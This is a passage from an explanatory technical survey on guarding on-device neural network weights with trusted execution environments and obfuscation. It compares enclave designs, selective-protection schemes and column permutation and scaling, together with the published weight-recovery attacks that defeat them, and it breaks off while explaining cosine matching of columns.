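# Protecting neural network weights on user devices with trusted execution environments and obfuscation

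## Why a model on a user's device can be copied, and what an enclave can do

A neural network is a series of arithmetic operations, and nearly everything it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights and knows how the layers fit together can run the model without paying for it, sell it or train it further. While a company keeps a model on its own servers, customers see only the model's answers. Once the company installs the model on a phone, in a car or on a customer's machine, somebody else controls the hardware that holds the weights.

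One family of defences is meant to keep such a model usable on the device but hard to copy. These defences store a small set of secrets in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of the processor that even the device's owner and operating system should not be able to read. Most of the arithmetic runs on the graphics processor (GPU), which is fast but lacks this protection, so the weights sent there are disguised, a technique called obfuscation.

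Companies have several reasons to put models on users' devices despite the risk of copying. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes firms that will not send trade secrets to an outside provider, and machines such as self-driving cars that cannot wait for a remote server or rely on a connection to one. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that an assistant running on a phone can use personal data without sending it anywhere, and that running the model there costs less.

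### Reading weights off a device

*SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a USENIX Security survey of on-device model theft, sorts attacks by where the attacker looks. An app's installation package is the easiest place, since anyone can download and unpack it. If the developer has encrypted the model file, the attacker can run the app and search the device's memory for the decrypted weights, because ordinary software has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. Attackers can also intercept traffic between chips. Hermes, one attack in the survey, rebuilt an entire network from unencrypted data on PCIe, the link that connects a processor to its GPU. An attacker who can read none of this can still query the model and train an imitation on its answers.

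Nayan and colleagues then tried some of these attacks on real apps. They collected 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct, from about 210,000 Android packages dating from 2020 onwards. Using an existing unpacking tool, they obtained a readable model in 48.81% of all cases, and in 33.83% after removing duplicates. The gap suggests that models shared by many apps are left unprotected more often than models that appear only once. These figures describe app developers in general, and a company with an expensive language model has more reason to protect it.

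Encrypting a model file adds little delay, since a Pixel 6 phone decrypted a 1 MB file in 0.02 seconds, and it stops bulk collection of models from app packages. Reading models from memory was also harder than earlier research had suggested. Nayan and colleagues used a tool that had once recovered models through three layers of encryption, but they got no complete model from the ten encrypted ones they picked. Some apps would not run under the tool, banking apps required a local account, others required a phone number from a particular country, and it was hard to tell where in memory a model began and ended. Most of these problems would be much smaller for a customer who wants one particular model and already has the account than for a researcher working through many unfamiliar apps.

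### Enclaves and their memory

An enclave is meant to prevent outside access to its memory. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues, 2025) defines a trusted execution environment (TEE) as one that gives some assurance, with help from the hardware, that outsiders cannot read the data inside or change the data or code. The paper uses "enclave" for a single application running in a TEE, but the two terms are interchangeable for the purpose of protecting weights. The assurance should hold even if an attacker controls the operating system, the firmware and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). It does not cover bugs in the enclave's own code and usually does not cover physical attacks on the hardware, and the owner can still switch the machine off. Everything outside the enclave, including ordinary memory and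 the GPU, is untrusted. Some papers call this untrusted side the rich execution environment.

The available designs differ considerably in what they isolate and how much memory they protect. The comparison below draws on Michaud and colleagues, Saini and colleagues, and, for recent server chips, Intel.

| Technology | What it isolates | Protected memory | Typical machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX, first version | Part of one program | About 128 MB | Personal computers from 2015 |
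| Intel SGX, recent servers | Part of one program | Up to 512 GB per processor socket | Xeon servers |
| Arm TrustZone | A small second operating system and its apps | Usually 16 to 64 MB | Phones, embedded devices |
| AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX, Arm CCA | A whole virtual machine | Gigabytes | Mostly servers |

All the enclaves on an early SGX machine share 128 MB of protected memory, and the hardware uses some of it for bookkeeping. *Leaking Queries On Secure Stream Processing Systems* (2025) reports that applications can use about 90 MB. On servers, the limit was 256 MB until Intel's third-generation Xeon Scalable chips, which used a different method of memory encryption that removed the on-chip structures responsible for the limit. Personal computers never got this increase, because Intel dropped SGX from its personal chips with the 11th and 12th generations.

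SGX enclaves large enough for a language model exist on servers but not on laptops. A server can still count as a user's device. *Game of Arrows*, by Wang, Dong and colleagues, breaks several published methods of disguising weights and proposes a new one called ArrowCloak. It gives financial institutions as an example of the user, but its speed tests ran on a Core i7-8700, a desktop chip from before Intel withdrew SGX from such chips.

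Protecting a model is harder on phones. TrustZone, which Arm introduced in 2004, divides the processor between a normal world, where Android and its apps run, and a secure world with its own small operating system. A memory controller protects eight regions for the secure world, each of which must be one unbroken stretch of physical memory. Such stretches are hard to find once a phone has been running for a while, so existing systems usually reserve the secure memory at start-up, typically 16 to 64 MB. This works for a fingerprint checker but not for Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open language model. According to *TZ-LLM*, that model needs 8 GB even at 8 bits per weight, and phones have at most 24 GB for everything. The usual size is more a matter of practice than a hardware limit, and *TZ-LLM* is a system for enlarging the secure region on demand.

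Protected virtual machines put a whole operating system inside the boundary, so existing programs run without changes, but much more code has to be trustworthy. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes them as better suited to large models because they have more protected memory. Android has its own version, whose memory the main Android system cannot access even after an attacker has taken that system over, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Virtualization Framework (AVF) overview*. Typical workloads are still tiny, such as the biometrics and digital rights management that Cha (2025) mentions in *A Linux VM on Android via AVF*.

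Even for virtual machines with ample memory, Saini and colleagues identify computing speed as the main bottleneck, because the enclave runs on the CPU and the GPU is outside it. Some recent data-centre GPUs have their own protected modes, but the designs that rely on obfuscation assume a GPU without one.

### What a layer computes

Whether an enclave and an untrusted GPU can share the work depends on the arithmetic inside a layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, text enters a layer as a table of numbers X, with one row for each token (a word or a piece of one) and n numbers in each row. A linear layer multiplies this table by a weight matrix W and produces

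Y = XW.

The processor computes each entry of Y by multiplying a row of X by a column of W, number by number, and adding up the results. Each column of W therefore produces one column of Y. The whole product takes n²l multiplications for l tokens and an n-by-n matrix W.

In *Game of Arrows*, Wang and colleagues attribute about 66% of a model's operations to its linear layers. About 25% are multiplications inside attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. These multiply activations, the numbers the model computes from the user's input, by other activations and use no stored weights. Everything else, such as normalisation and activation functions, makes up less than 8%. The shares vary with the length of the text because the number of operations in attention grows with the square of the number of tokens.

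An enclave can easily run the small steps because they mostly handle each number once, so their operation count grows with nl rather than n²l. For BERT-Base, an older language model with n = 768, and a text of l = 128 tokens, multiplying by one square weight matrix takes about 75 million multiplications, while a step that handles each number once takes about 98,000 operations.

An enclave cannot easily run a large language model's linear layers. Saini and colleagues examined one matrix from each layer of Llama-3-8B. The matrix takes up 112 MB at 16 bits per weight, which is more than an early SGX enclave can use, and 224 MB in the 32-bit integers that their calculation required. Multiplying one vector by this matrix inside an enclave took more than 70 milliseconds. The model has 32 layers, so this multiplication alone would add over two seconds to every token. The linear layers therefore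 have to run on the GPU, outside the enclave, even though they contain the valuable weights.

### Obfuscate, compute, recover

Almost every design answers this with the same three-step pipeline. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, set it out in general form:

1. The enclave applies a secret transformation O to the weights and releases W' = O(W) to the untrusted side.
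2. The GPU multiplies as usual and returns XW'.
3. The enclave undoes the effect of the transformation on the product, which leaves it with XW.

The enclave then carries out the steps that need little computation, such as normalisation, and sends out the input for the next linear layer. This repeats through the whole model.

A toy example shows why it can work. Suppose O multiplies every weight by 5. The GPU returns 5XW, and the enclave divides by 5 to get exactly XW. Multiplying by 5 would be useless as protection, but the enclave does only one division per output number, and the GPU does the whole matrix multiplication without receiving W.

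The secret numbers used to make O (here, the 5) are the keys, and they stay in the enclave. Many designs replace them from time to time, which is called a key refresh. Each refresh puts a new disguised version of the same matrix on the untrusted side, and an attacker can record each version as one view. The GPU also needs X, so designs commonly add masks to the activations before sending them out of the enclave. Moving data between the enclave and the GPU adds overhead. In a protected virtual machine, for example, data bound for the GPU first moves from private memory to a shared area and then over PCIe.

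Zhou and colleagues require three things of the transformation: recovery must be exact, it must take far less computation inside the enclave than computing XW would, and the disguised weights must not help anyone build a copy. The toy version fails only the secrecy requirement. A scheme that fails only the computation requirement is just as easy to find, and its failure explains much about the designs people propose.

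Let R be a matrix of the same size as W, filled with independent random numbers, and release W' = W + R. Such a mask is dense: it changes every entry and follows no pattern, and Zhou and colleagues rate its security as strong. The GPU returns

X(W + R) = XW + XR,

and the enclave has to subtract XR. But R has as many entries as W and nothing in it permits a shortcut, so computing XR takes the same n²l multiplications as computing XW. An enclave that could manage this could have computed XW by itself and left the GPU out of it. It cannot do the work in advance either, because X depends on what the user types.

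A workable scheme needs a transformation with some structure so that the enclave can undo it with little computation, but attackers look for the same structure. For example, the mask might change only a few entries, or the transformation might only reorder the columns.

### The attacker, and how to score a theft

Most papers in this field test against roughly the same attacker, the device's owner. The owner is what cryptographers call honest but curious, and lets the protocol run as designed but records everything outside the enclave, including the disguised weights, the GPU's inputs and results, and whatever becomes visible after each key refresh. The papers assume that the owner cannot break into the enclave. The company made its private model, called the victim model, by fine-tuning a public base model, which means training it further on the company's own data. The owner can work out which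 base model the company used and download it. The owner has also collected a little labelled data for the task by querying the victim model, typically less than 1% as much as the company trained on.

The assumption that the secret model was fine-tuned from a public one is realistic, because training from scratch is expensive. It favours the attacker, who can start from public weights that are close to the secret ones. Wang and colleagues accept in *Game of Arrows* that weaker obfuscation may be enough for a model that was not fine-tuned from a public one. The assumption that the device's owner follows the protocol favours the defender. Designs often add a separate check that the GPU has computed correctly, and Saini and colleagues drop the assumption and let the attacker also alter the traffic between the enclave and the GPU.

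The owner does not need the exact weights. The aim is a surrogate model that does the victim's task about as well, and Zhou and colleagues count a theft as successful when the surrogate comes within five percentage points of the victim's accuracy. Two baselines give that accuracy a scale. The white-box baseline is the surrogate's accuracy when the attacker sees all the weights. The black-box baseline is its accuracy when the attacker sees none of them and can only query the model. Zhou and colleagues spell out the procedure most clearly. For the black-box figure they fine-tune the public base model on the same 1% of task data that the attacker would have. For the white-box figure they fine-tune the victim model itself on that data. Papers then report

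ratio = accuracy of the surrogate ÷ black-box accuracy.

A ratio of 1 means the disguised weights gave the attacker no measurable help. A ratio below 1 is no better for the defender, because the attacker can discard the disguised weights if they make the attack worse and start from the public base model instead.

The ratio is meaningful only beside the white-box ratio from the same experiment, because black-box accuracy varies a lot between papers. Both *Game of Arrows* and a later paper by Zhou and colleagues test ViT-Base, an image model, on CIFAR-100, a standard set of pictures in 100 categories. *Game of Arrows* reports 93% white-box accuracy and 44% black-box accuracy, while the later paper reports 90% and 68%. Complete theft of the model therefore gives a ratio of 2.10 in the first paper and 1.32 in the second. On tasks with only two possible answers, the ratio can hardly go above 2,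 because guessing already gets about half of them right.

Defenders aim to limit an attacker to black-box access, which means sending queries and seeing the answers. Even if a company kept its model on its own servers, anyone who could query it could train an imitation on the answers. An enclave that hid every weight perfectly would put the device's owner in the same position as that company's customers. Obfuscation can remove the extra advantage of having the device, but it isn't meant to prevent imitation through queries.

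It is less clear how much theft by querying achieves in practice. When Nayan and colleagues reran ML-Doctor, a published toolkit for such attacks, in its original setting, they got accuracies of 92% to 94%. They could not test it on real apps because none of the eight models they had in the right format would load. They also doubt that the attack is practical on small devices, where even an attack designed to use few queries, around 10,000, would noticeably raise power consumption and might give the attacker away. Defenders can watch for odd patterns of queries or distort the answers slightly. One distortion method in the survey cut the imitation's accuracy by up to 65% while lowering the protected model's accuracy by 1% to 2%. Attackers can respond in turn, for example by querying with ordinary public data that shows no odd pattern.

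Experimenters also choose the 1% budget, and the black-box level rises as the attacker collects more data. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang and colleagues varied the budget from 1% to 50% of the victim's training data on four language tasks, once with ArrowCloak in place and once with the whole model inside the enclave. The surrogate was more accurate at 50% than at 1% in both cases. Across the budgets, its accuracy against ArrowCloak averaged 1.10 times its accuracy against the fully enclosed model.

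## Protecting only part of the model

Enclaves have little memory and slow arithmetic, so selective protection guards only the part of a model that seems to matter most and leaves every other weight readable outside the enclave. Some designs run a few chosen layers entirely inside the enclave. Others corrupt a small number of weights, so that the copy outside gives useless answers, and keep the corrections in the enclave. Both approaches add little overhead and worked in the experiments that introduced them, but they do much worse against an attacker who has the public base model.

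### Hiding layers and corrupting weights

*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) splits image-recognition networks by depth. The first layers run in the normal world of an Arm chip. Their output passes through shared memory into a TrustZone enclave, which runs the remaining layers and returns the prediction. Mo and colleagues hid the last layers because early layers learn general features, such as colours, while late layers are more specific to the task and the training data.

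DarkneTZ mainly defends against membership inference rather than copying. Membership inference is an attack that works out whether the training data contained a particular record, such as one person's photograph. On a development board with 16 MiB of secure memory, hiding only the output layer made the attack no better than guessing and added about 3% to the processor time for a prediction.

Magnitude, another early design, selects individual weights instead of layers. It protects those with the largest absolute values, assuming they matter most. In *NNSplitter*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2023) looked for a much smaller set of weights that would do more damage to the model if changed. Unlike a dense mask, such sparse changes take little computation to undo, because the enclave does only one multiplication per changed weight for each row of X.

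NNSplitter chooses and changes the weights in three steps:

1. It considers only weights within a tiny distance of a constant c. For ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on the ten-category CIFAR-10 pictures, c was −0.0012 and the distance 0.00008. The enclave can then store c once, with a list of positions, instead of a separate original value for each weight.
2. A controller trained by reinforcement learning picks filters, the groups of weights that each produce one output channel. It earns a higher reward the further the model's accuracy falls.
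3. An optimiser changes the eligible weights in those filters to make the model's errors as large as possible. It changes as few weights as it can and keeps the new values within 95% of the model's original extremes.

Changing 275 of ResNet-18's 11 million weights, about 0.002%, cut its accuracy from 93.07% to 10%, the same as random guessing. Using the same optimiser to change 275 randomly chosen weights only reduced accuracy to 91.35%. With the corrections from the enclave, accuracy returned to 93.07%.

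Zhou, Luo and colleagues also tried to repair the corrupted models. Cutting back the most extreme weights never brought accuracy to 50%. Fine-tuning a different network, VGG-11, on 10% of the original training data brought its accuracy to 48.75%, compared with 92.39% before the corruption.

The second result did not hold up well. Bai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom*, fine-tuned NNSplitter's corrupted ResNet-18 on 10% of the data and reached 93.00% accuracy, practically the same as the protected model's. Success depended on the learning rate (the size of the steps in training), but an attacker can try several. On AlexNet, an older image network, one rate left accuracy at 10% and a smaller one restored it to 84%.

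An attacker can also find the corrupted weights and repair only those. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) describes one method, which it credits to GroupCover, another defence. The attacker sorts the weights by size and plots them. Ordinary trained weights form a smooth curve, but corrupted ones gather in clusters that break it. The attacker then retrains the weights in those clusters and keeps the rest. NNSplitter's limit on extreme values does not prevent this, because corrupted weights can lie within the normal range and still form clusters.

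An attacker could probably undo most of the damage NNSplitter does to the model, without any training, by finding the suspicious weights and setting them to zero. This would work because the original values of the corrupted weights all lay close to c, which is nearly zero. For designs that hide larger weights or whole layers, the attacker can use the weights of the public base model as a good first guess at the missing values.

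### What an attacker with a public model recovers

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested how far this guess takes an attacker. They reviewed fifteen designs that divide a network between an enclave and a GPU, excluded five that did not fit their requirements, and sorted the other ten into five groups. They then attacked one design from each group:

- DarkneTZ, with the final classification layer in the enclave.
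- Serdab, with the first four layers in the enclave.
- Magnitude, with the largest 1% of weights in the enclave.
- SOTER, with a random 20% of layers in the enclave and the others multiplied by a secret number.
- ShadowNet, which keeps only the non-linear steps in the enclave and obfuscates all the weights it sends out.

The attacker starts with a public model of the same architecture and copies in every weight that is readable on the device, keeping the public values for the rest. For ShadowNet, the attacker first uses the public model to undo the obfuscation. After copying the weights, the attacker queries the victim model within the usual 1% budget and fine-tunes the patched model on the answers.

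The attacker can also use the surrogate for membership inference, which means working out whether a given picture was in the victim model's training data. The enclave releases only the predicted label, but the attacker can read the surrogate's confidence in each prediction. Networks tend to be more confident about examples from their own training data, and a surrogate close enough to the victim shows some of the same difference. The attacker trains a small classifier on the confidence scores to detect it.

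Zhang and colleagues ran both attacks on three image networks and four datasets, twelve cases in all. The table gives the ratio to black-box accuracy, averaged over these cases.

| What the design protects | Model stealing | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box baseline) | 4.28 | 1.39 |
| Non-linear steps, other layers obfuscated (ShadowNet) | 4.28 | 1.39 |
| First four layers (Serdab) | 4.03 | 1.34 |
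| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 3.92 | 1.28 |
| Largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 3.91 | 1.25 |
| Random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 3.76 | 1.16 |
| Everything (black-box baseline) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ratios for stealing are so high partly because the black-box attacker did badly. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, that attacker reached only 19.88% accuracy, even when starting from a public model. An attacker with the unprotected model got 95.91%, and the surrogates reached 93.94% against Serdab, 92.61% against SOTER, 89.92% against Magnitude and 87.55% against DarkneTZ. If a theft has to come within five points of the victim to count, the last two narrowly fail, but that would hardly help the company. Protection did help in a few cases. For AlexNet on STL-10, another image dataset, SOTER held the attacker to 37.60%, compared with 76.55% for the unprotected model.

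DarkneTZ also protected against membership inference, its original purpose, much less well than earlier experiments had suggested. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, hiding the last layer lowered the attack's accuracy only from 82.75% to 81.10%, where guessing gives 50%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the earlier experiments assumed a weaker attacker, who did not start from a public model.

Protecting more of the model can reduce the attacks to the black-box level, but the enclave then usually has to do most of the network's computation. Zhang and colleagues enlarged the protected part step by step and measured how much computation the enclave was doing when the attacks reached that level. For model stealing, the average was 82% when they protected the last layers, 91% for the largest weights, and 95% for either the first layers or random layers. The amount also varied unpredictably. With AlexNet,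 protecting the last layers took 39% of the computation on two datasets and 100% on the other two.

No fixed choice of which part to protect was both safe against stealing and fast. Zhang and colleagues put the speed of an enclave at about one thirtieth of a GPU's. At that speed, a network with 82% of its computation in the enclave would take about 83% as long as one run entirely inside it, not counting the time to move data between the enclave and the GPU. A company could search for a better split for each model, but it would have to run the attack on every candidate to know whether it was safe.

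Membership inference was easier to stop. Protecting the last layers took 17% of the computation on average and at most 24%. DarkneTZ's split was therefore reasonable for its original purpose, although hiding only the final layer was not enough.

### Training the private part separately

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to dividing the model after training it, as all five designs do. By then, fine-tuning has changed weights throughout the network, so any part left outside the trusted execution environment contains some of the information the company wanted to hide.

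*TBNet* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) changes the network before dividing it, mainly because of the data that crosses the enclave's boundary. If hidden layers sit between readable ones, an attacker can record the hidden layers' inputs and outputs and use them to train substitutes. TBNet therefore uses two parallel branches, one inside the enclave and one outside. The outer branch starts as a copy of the victim model. Its results at each layer enter the enclave and are added to those of the inner branch, and only the final prediction comes back out. The two branches train together, which moves part of the victim's knowledge into the enclave. Pruning then removes the least useful channels from both. Finally, the outer branch reverts to an earlier round of pruning so that its shape does not reveal the inner branch's.

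On a Raspberry Pi, TBNet used up to 2.45 times less secure memory than running the whole victim model in the enclave, but it was at most 1.22 times faster. The enclave still has to run a complete network, though a slimmer one. The outer branch still learns from the private data, so TBNet does not fully remove the problem that Zhang and colleagues identified.

Their own remedy, TEESlice, removes it by dividing the model before training:

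1. The company takes a public model as the backbone and never trains its weights on private data.
2. It attaches small extra layers, called slices, that carry information from one backbone layer to another nearby. Each slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it feeds.
3. It trains the slices on its private data, together with a number for each slice that sets how strongly the slice affects the result. The training objective penalises complexity as well as errors.
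4. It removes the slices with the smallest of these numbers and retrains the rest. It repeats this as long as the model's accuracy stays above 99% of the accuracy of an ordinary fine-tuned model.
5. It puts the remaining slices and the backbone's non-linear steps in the enclave, and the backbone's linear layers on the GPU.

The GPU then holds only weights that anybody can download, so reading them gives the attacker nothing new. The enclave has to mask the activations it sends out, because an attacker might otherwise learn to imitate the slices from their inputs and outputs.

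In the same twelve cases, the attacker's ratio for model stealing was 1.23, and membership inference did no better than guessing. The 1.23 does not seem to reflect a leak, because Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and a model entirely inside the enclave when they varied the number of queries from 50 to 30,000.

The slices and other protected steps took 5% of the computation on average. On a desktop computer with an early SGX enclave, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images per second, compared with 1.6 to 7.7 for the fully enclosed networks and 103 to 495 for the unprotected ones. Accuracy fell by a relative 0.34% on average, excluding AlexNet, which gained accuracy because the backbone was a better network. The largest loss was on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 79.94% to 76.79%.

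Training with TEESlice does not have to take longer than usual, since Zhang and colleagues divided the usual training time equally between the first round of slice training and the pruning. But a company that has already fine-tuned a model has to train again to use TEESlice, whereas NNSplitter and DarkneTZ can protect a finished model. TEESlice also needs a good public model to start from, and the private knowledge has to fit into small additions to that model.

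Language models often meet these conditions. Zhang and colleagues tried TEESlice on BART, an older language model, with three classification tasks. Surrogates averaged 55.49%, against 56.05% for a fully enclosed model and 81.46% for an unprotected one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TEESlice*, extend the method to large language models with LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique that leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices A and B beside it. The layer then computes

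XW + XAB.

Only A and B contain private knowledge. If W is an n × n matrix and A has r columns, the private term takes 2nr multiplications per token instead of n². With n = 4,096 and r = 8, that is about 66,000 instead of 16.8 million, or 256 times fewer. Li and colleagues report that this approach gives the same level of protection as putting the whole model in the enclave.

### Choosing the protected part more carefully

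Two later papers return to models that a company has already trained, and argue that careful selection can protect them. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) accept that no fixed choice works, so *TensorShield* selects which tensors, here the separate blocks of weights within a network, to protect in each model. It scores each block by multiplying two quantities. One is how much the block's weights contributed, on average, to reducing the model's errors in training. The other is how far the block's attention, meaning the parts of a picture that most affect its decision, has moved from that of the same block in the public model. An important block can still score low if the public model already does the same job, since stealing it would gain the attacker little.

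Sun and colleagues then protect the highest-scoring blocks and simulate a theft. To avoid training a surrogate for the usual 100 rounds for every candidate selection, they compare how fast it learns in the first 20 or so rounds with how fast it learns when the whole model is hidden. They look for the smallest selection that keeps the thief within one percentage point of the black-box level.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, protecting about 8% of the weights was enough. Hiding the last four layers, as in DarkneTZ, covered more than 85% of the weights and still failed. Across four image networks and four datasets, TensorShield held model stealing to 1.03 times the black-box level and membership inference to 1.00 times. On a mobile development board, it was on average 4.3 times faster than running the whole model in the enclave. Sun and colleagues, who developed TensorShield, leave language models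 to future work.

These tests used much the same attacks as Zhang and colleagues, including a public base model, so they are a fair answer to the earlier results. They do not cover an attacker who observes the data entering and leaving a protected block. To save time, TensorShield masks only the activations that help membership inference, and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 it masked none. An attacker who can see both the input X and the output Y of a hidden linear layer can solve Y = XW for the weights W, which has only one solution once X has as many linearly independent rows as W has rows. Non-linear steps inside the enclave would complicate the calculation. Still, the search cannot detect this leak, because its simulated attacker learns only from the readable weights and the model's final labels.

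Phantom leaves the original weights unchanged and adds decoy layers that spoil the result. To choose where to put them, Bai and colleagues insert one small layer at each possible position in turn, train it to cause as many errors as possible, and then fine-tune the spoiled model on 10% of the training data. The best positions are those where accuracy recovers least. They then use reinforcement learning to choose which decoys to add at the three best positions. The GPU computes the real and the decoy paths, and the enclave uses a secret key to select the real one. On a server with a recent SGX enclave, a batch of 100 images took 11.3 milliseconds, compared with 17.4 for TEESlice.

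Bai and colleagues tested Phantom against two attacks. In the first, the spoiled models averaged about 9% accuracy after fine-tuning on 10% of the training data, while networks trained from scratch on the same data averaged 51%. In the second, which used 30,000 queries, surrogate models did no better than guessing. The researchers conclude that Phantom is safer than TEESlice, whose backbone reached 79% accuracy after the same fine-tuning.

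That comparison is misleading because TEESlice's backbone is a public model. Anyone with 10% of the training data could reach 79% without the device, and would have no reason to start from Phantom's spoiled model. The query result is also hard to apply to a device's owner. An owner who uses the model normally gets correct answers and can train on them, so the attacker whose surrogate did no better than guessing was probably querying the model without its key.

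Neither attack tries to remove the decoys. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned their victim models from public ones, so an attacker who obtained the spoiled model could compare its layers with the public versions. The real layers should resemble their public counterparts, and the decoys have none. Deleting the decoys would then be enough to recover the company's original weights. Bai and colleagues say that their software masks the weights before sending them to the GPU, but their fine-tuning attack assumes that the attacker has obtained the spoiled model.

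## Shuffling and scaling weights, and why column directions give them away

Any weights left readable outside the enclave help an attacker, so another group of designs disguises every matrix it sends to the GPU. Most of these designs permute the matrix's columns into a secret order and scale each column by its own secret number. The enclave can undo both operations with very little work. However, neither operation changes a column's direction, and an attacker with the public base model can use the directions to undo the disguise.

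### How the enclave recovers the result

Two extra matrices describe these operations. D has the secret scaling numbers along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Π is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying W by D scales its columns, and multiplying the result by Π reorders them, so the enclave releases

W' = WDΠ.

The GPU returns XW', which equals (XW)DΠ, because the grouping of factors makes no difference in matrix multiplication. The columns of the correct result XW therefore undergo the same scaling and reordering as the columns of the weights. The enclave puts the columns of the GPU's result back in order and divides each one by its secret number:

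XW = (XW')Π⁻¹D⁻¹.

The enclave needs only a list of n positions and a list of n numbers, so it does not have to carry out these multiplications in full. For a text of l tokens, the result has nl entries, and the enclave moves and divides each entry once. This takes on the order of nl operations, compared with n²l for the layer itself.

Wang and colleagues compared eight published schemes and found that the enclave's recovery work is of order nl in seven of them. The eighth, GroupCover, mixes columns together, so the enclave has to do more computation.

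### Four schemes

The simplest scheme multiplies a whole weight matrix W by one secret number μ, which *Soter* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) calls a blinding coin. The GPU receives μW and returns μXW, and the enclave multiplies the result by 1/μ to recover XW. Several disguised layers can run in a row on the GPU, even with a ReLU between them. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The enclave can then remove all the coins at once by dividing by their product.

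The same property of ReLU caused a leak, which Shen and colleagues found and closed. Suppose a GPU layer produces a result scaled by μ, and the enclave removes the factor, applies a ReLU and sends the output back to the GPU. An attacker who compares the numbers entering the enclave with those leaving it finds that the positive ones differ by a factor of exactly μ. Soter therefore uses separate coins for the steps inside the enclave, so the comparison reveals only a combination of two coins. It also replaces each coin after n² uses of the model, where n is the size of the matrix.

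Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *ShadowNet*, combine scaling and permutation with a mask. They designed their system for image networks, in which each filter corresponds to a column of W. ShadowNet multiplies each filter w by its own secret number λ and adds a random filter f of the same shape:

w' = λw + f.

Undoing a different mask for every filter would take the enclave as much work as computing the original layer, so ShadowNet uses a small pool of masks and has the GPU compute their outputs too. For a layer with 64 filters, it creates 12 masks and adds one to each scaled filter, reusing the masks. It then shuffles the 12 masks together with the 64 disguised filters. The enclave keeps a record of which of the 76 outputs belongs to which filter. For each number in a filter's output, it only has to subtract the corresponding number in the mask's output and divide by λ. The shuffle is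 meant to stop the attacker from telling the masks apart from the disguised filters.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *TransLinkGuard*, protect every layer of a transformer with permutation alone. They shuffle the rows of the three matrices at the start of each attention block. Each row of a weight matrix multiplies one feature of the input, so the shuffled rows work only with an input whose features are in the same secret order:

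(XΠ)(ΠᵀW) = XW.

Here Πᵀ is the permutation that undoes Π. The last matrix of the attention block has shuffled columns, so its output is already in the order that the next matrix expects. Later in the layer, the enclave rearranges the features from this layer's secret order into the next layer's. It adds a fresh mask to the activations before the GPU multiplies them by the matrix at that point, then subtracts the mask's effect from the result. The mask prevents the attacker from comparing the features before and after to work out the new order. The added work in the enclave was less than 0.1% of the model's operations.

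*TSQP* (2025) is a scheme for quantised networks, which store weights as small integers together with a scale s. Multiplying the integers by s gives the weights. According to Wang and colleagues, the enclave keeps s secret and multiplies the GPU's result by it:

W' = W/s, XW = s(XW').

TSQP also changes the weights themselves by adding a term to the training objective that favours weights unlike those of the public base model. This should make them harder to identify by comparison.

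### Why permutation looked safe

The n rows of a matrix can be ordered in n! ways, so an attacker's random guess has a 1 in n! chance of being right. Li, Xie and colleagues conclude that recovering weights protected by TransLinkGuard is impossible. For n = 4,096, the width of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, n! has 13,020 digits.

Their experiments seemed to confirm this. The attacker loaded the shuffled weights into a surrogate model and fine-tuned it on 1% of the training data. Across five language models and seven datasets, the surrogates averaged 1.01 times black-box accuracy, compared with 2.50 times for unprotected models. On school mathematics problems, the Llama2-7B surrogate answered 0.47% correctly, while the original model answered 42.68% correctly.

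Another of their attackers kept most of the network fixed and retrained one large matrix in each layer to do the enclave's reordering, and did slightly better. For RoBERTa, an older language model, this attack reached 78.12% accuracy on SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 75.80% for a black-box attacker and 94.03% for the unprotected model.

Neither attacker used the public base model to undo the permutation, although Li, Xie and colleagues knew of an attack that did. Zhang and colleagues had published that attack, against ShadowNet, in 2023. It first removes the masks, using the fact that random masks and trained weights have different distributions of values, and then recovers the order of the filters from the public model. When Li, Xie and colleagues compared TransLinkGuard with ShadowNet, they gave the attacker ShadowNet's weights already decoded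 by this method, and the surrogates averaged 2.23 times black-box accuracy. They didn't give the attacker the same help against TransLinkGuard, so the gap between 2.23 and 1.01 mostly reflects a difference in the tests.

### Matching columns by direction

An attacker who has a similar public matrix can identify each column separately instead of guessing the whole order at once. The table shows a small example with three matrices, with each column written as a list of numbers. The victim model's matrix W differs slightly from the public matrix P, as it would after fine-tuning. The enclave multiplies the columns of W by 0.5, 3 and 2, then puts the third column first to produce W'.

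| Matrix | First column | Second column | Third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, P | (8, 1, 2) | (1, 7, −3) | (−2, 3, 6) |
| Victim, W | (8, 2, 2) | (1, 7, −2) | (−2, 3, 7) |
| Disguised, W' | (−4, 6, 14) | (4, 1, 1) | (3, 21, −6) |

The enclave can recover the correct output from the GPU's result. For the input X = (1, 2, 1), the correct output XW is (14, 13, 11). The GPU computes (22, 7, 39) from the disguised matrix. The enclave divides these numbers by 2, 0.5 and 3 to get (11, 14, 13), then reorders them to get (14, 13, 11).

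The attacker sees only P and W'. No column of W' looks much like a column of P, but the comparison becomes easy once it ignores length. The cosine of the angle between two columns a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

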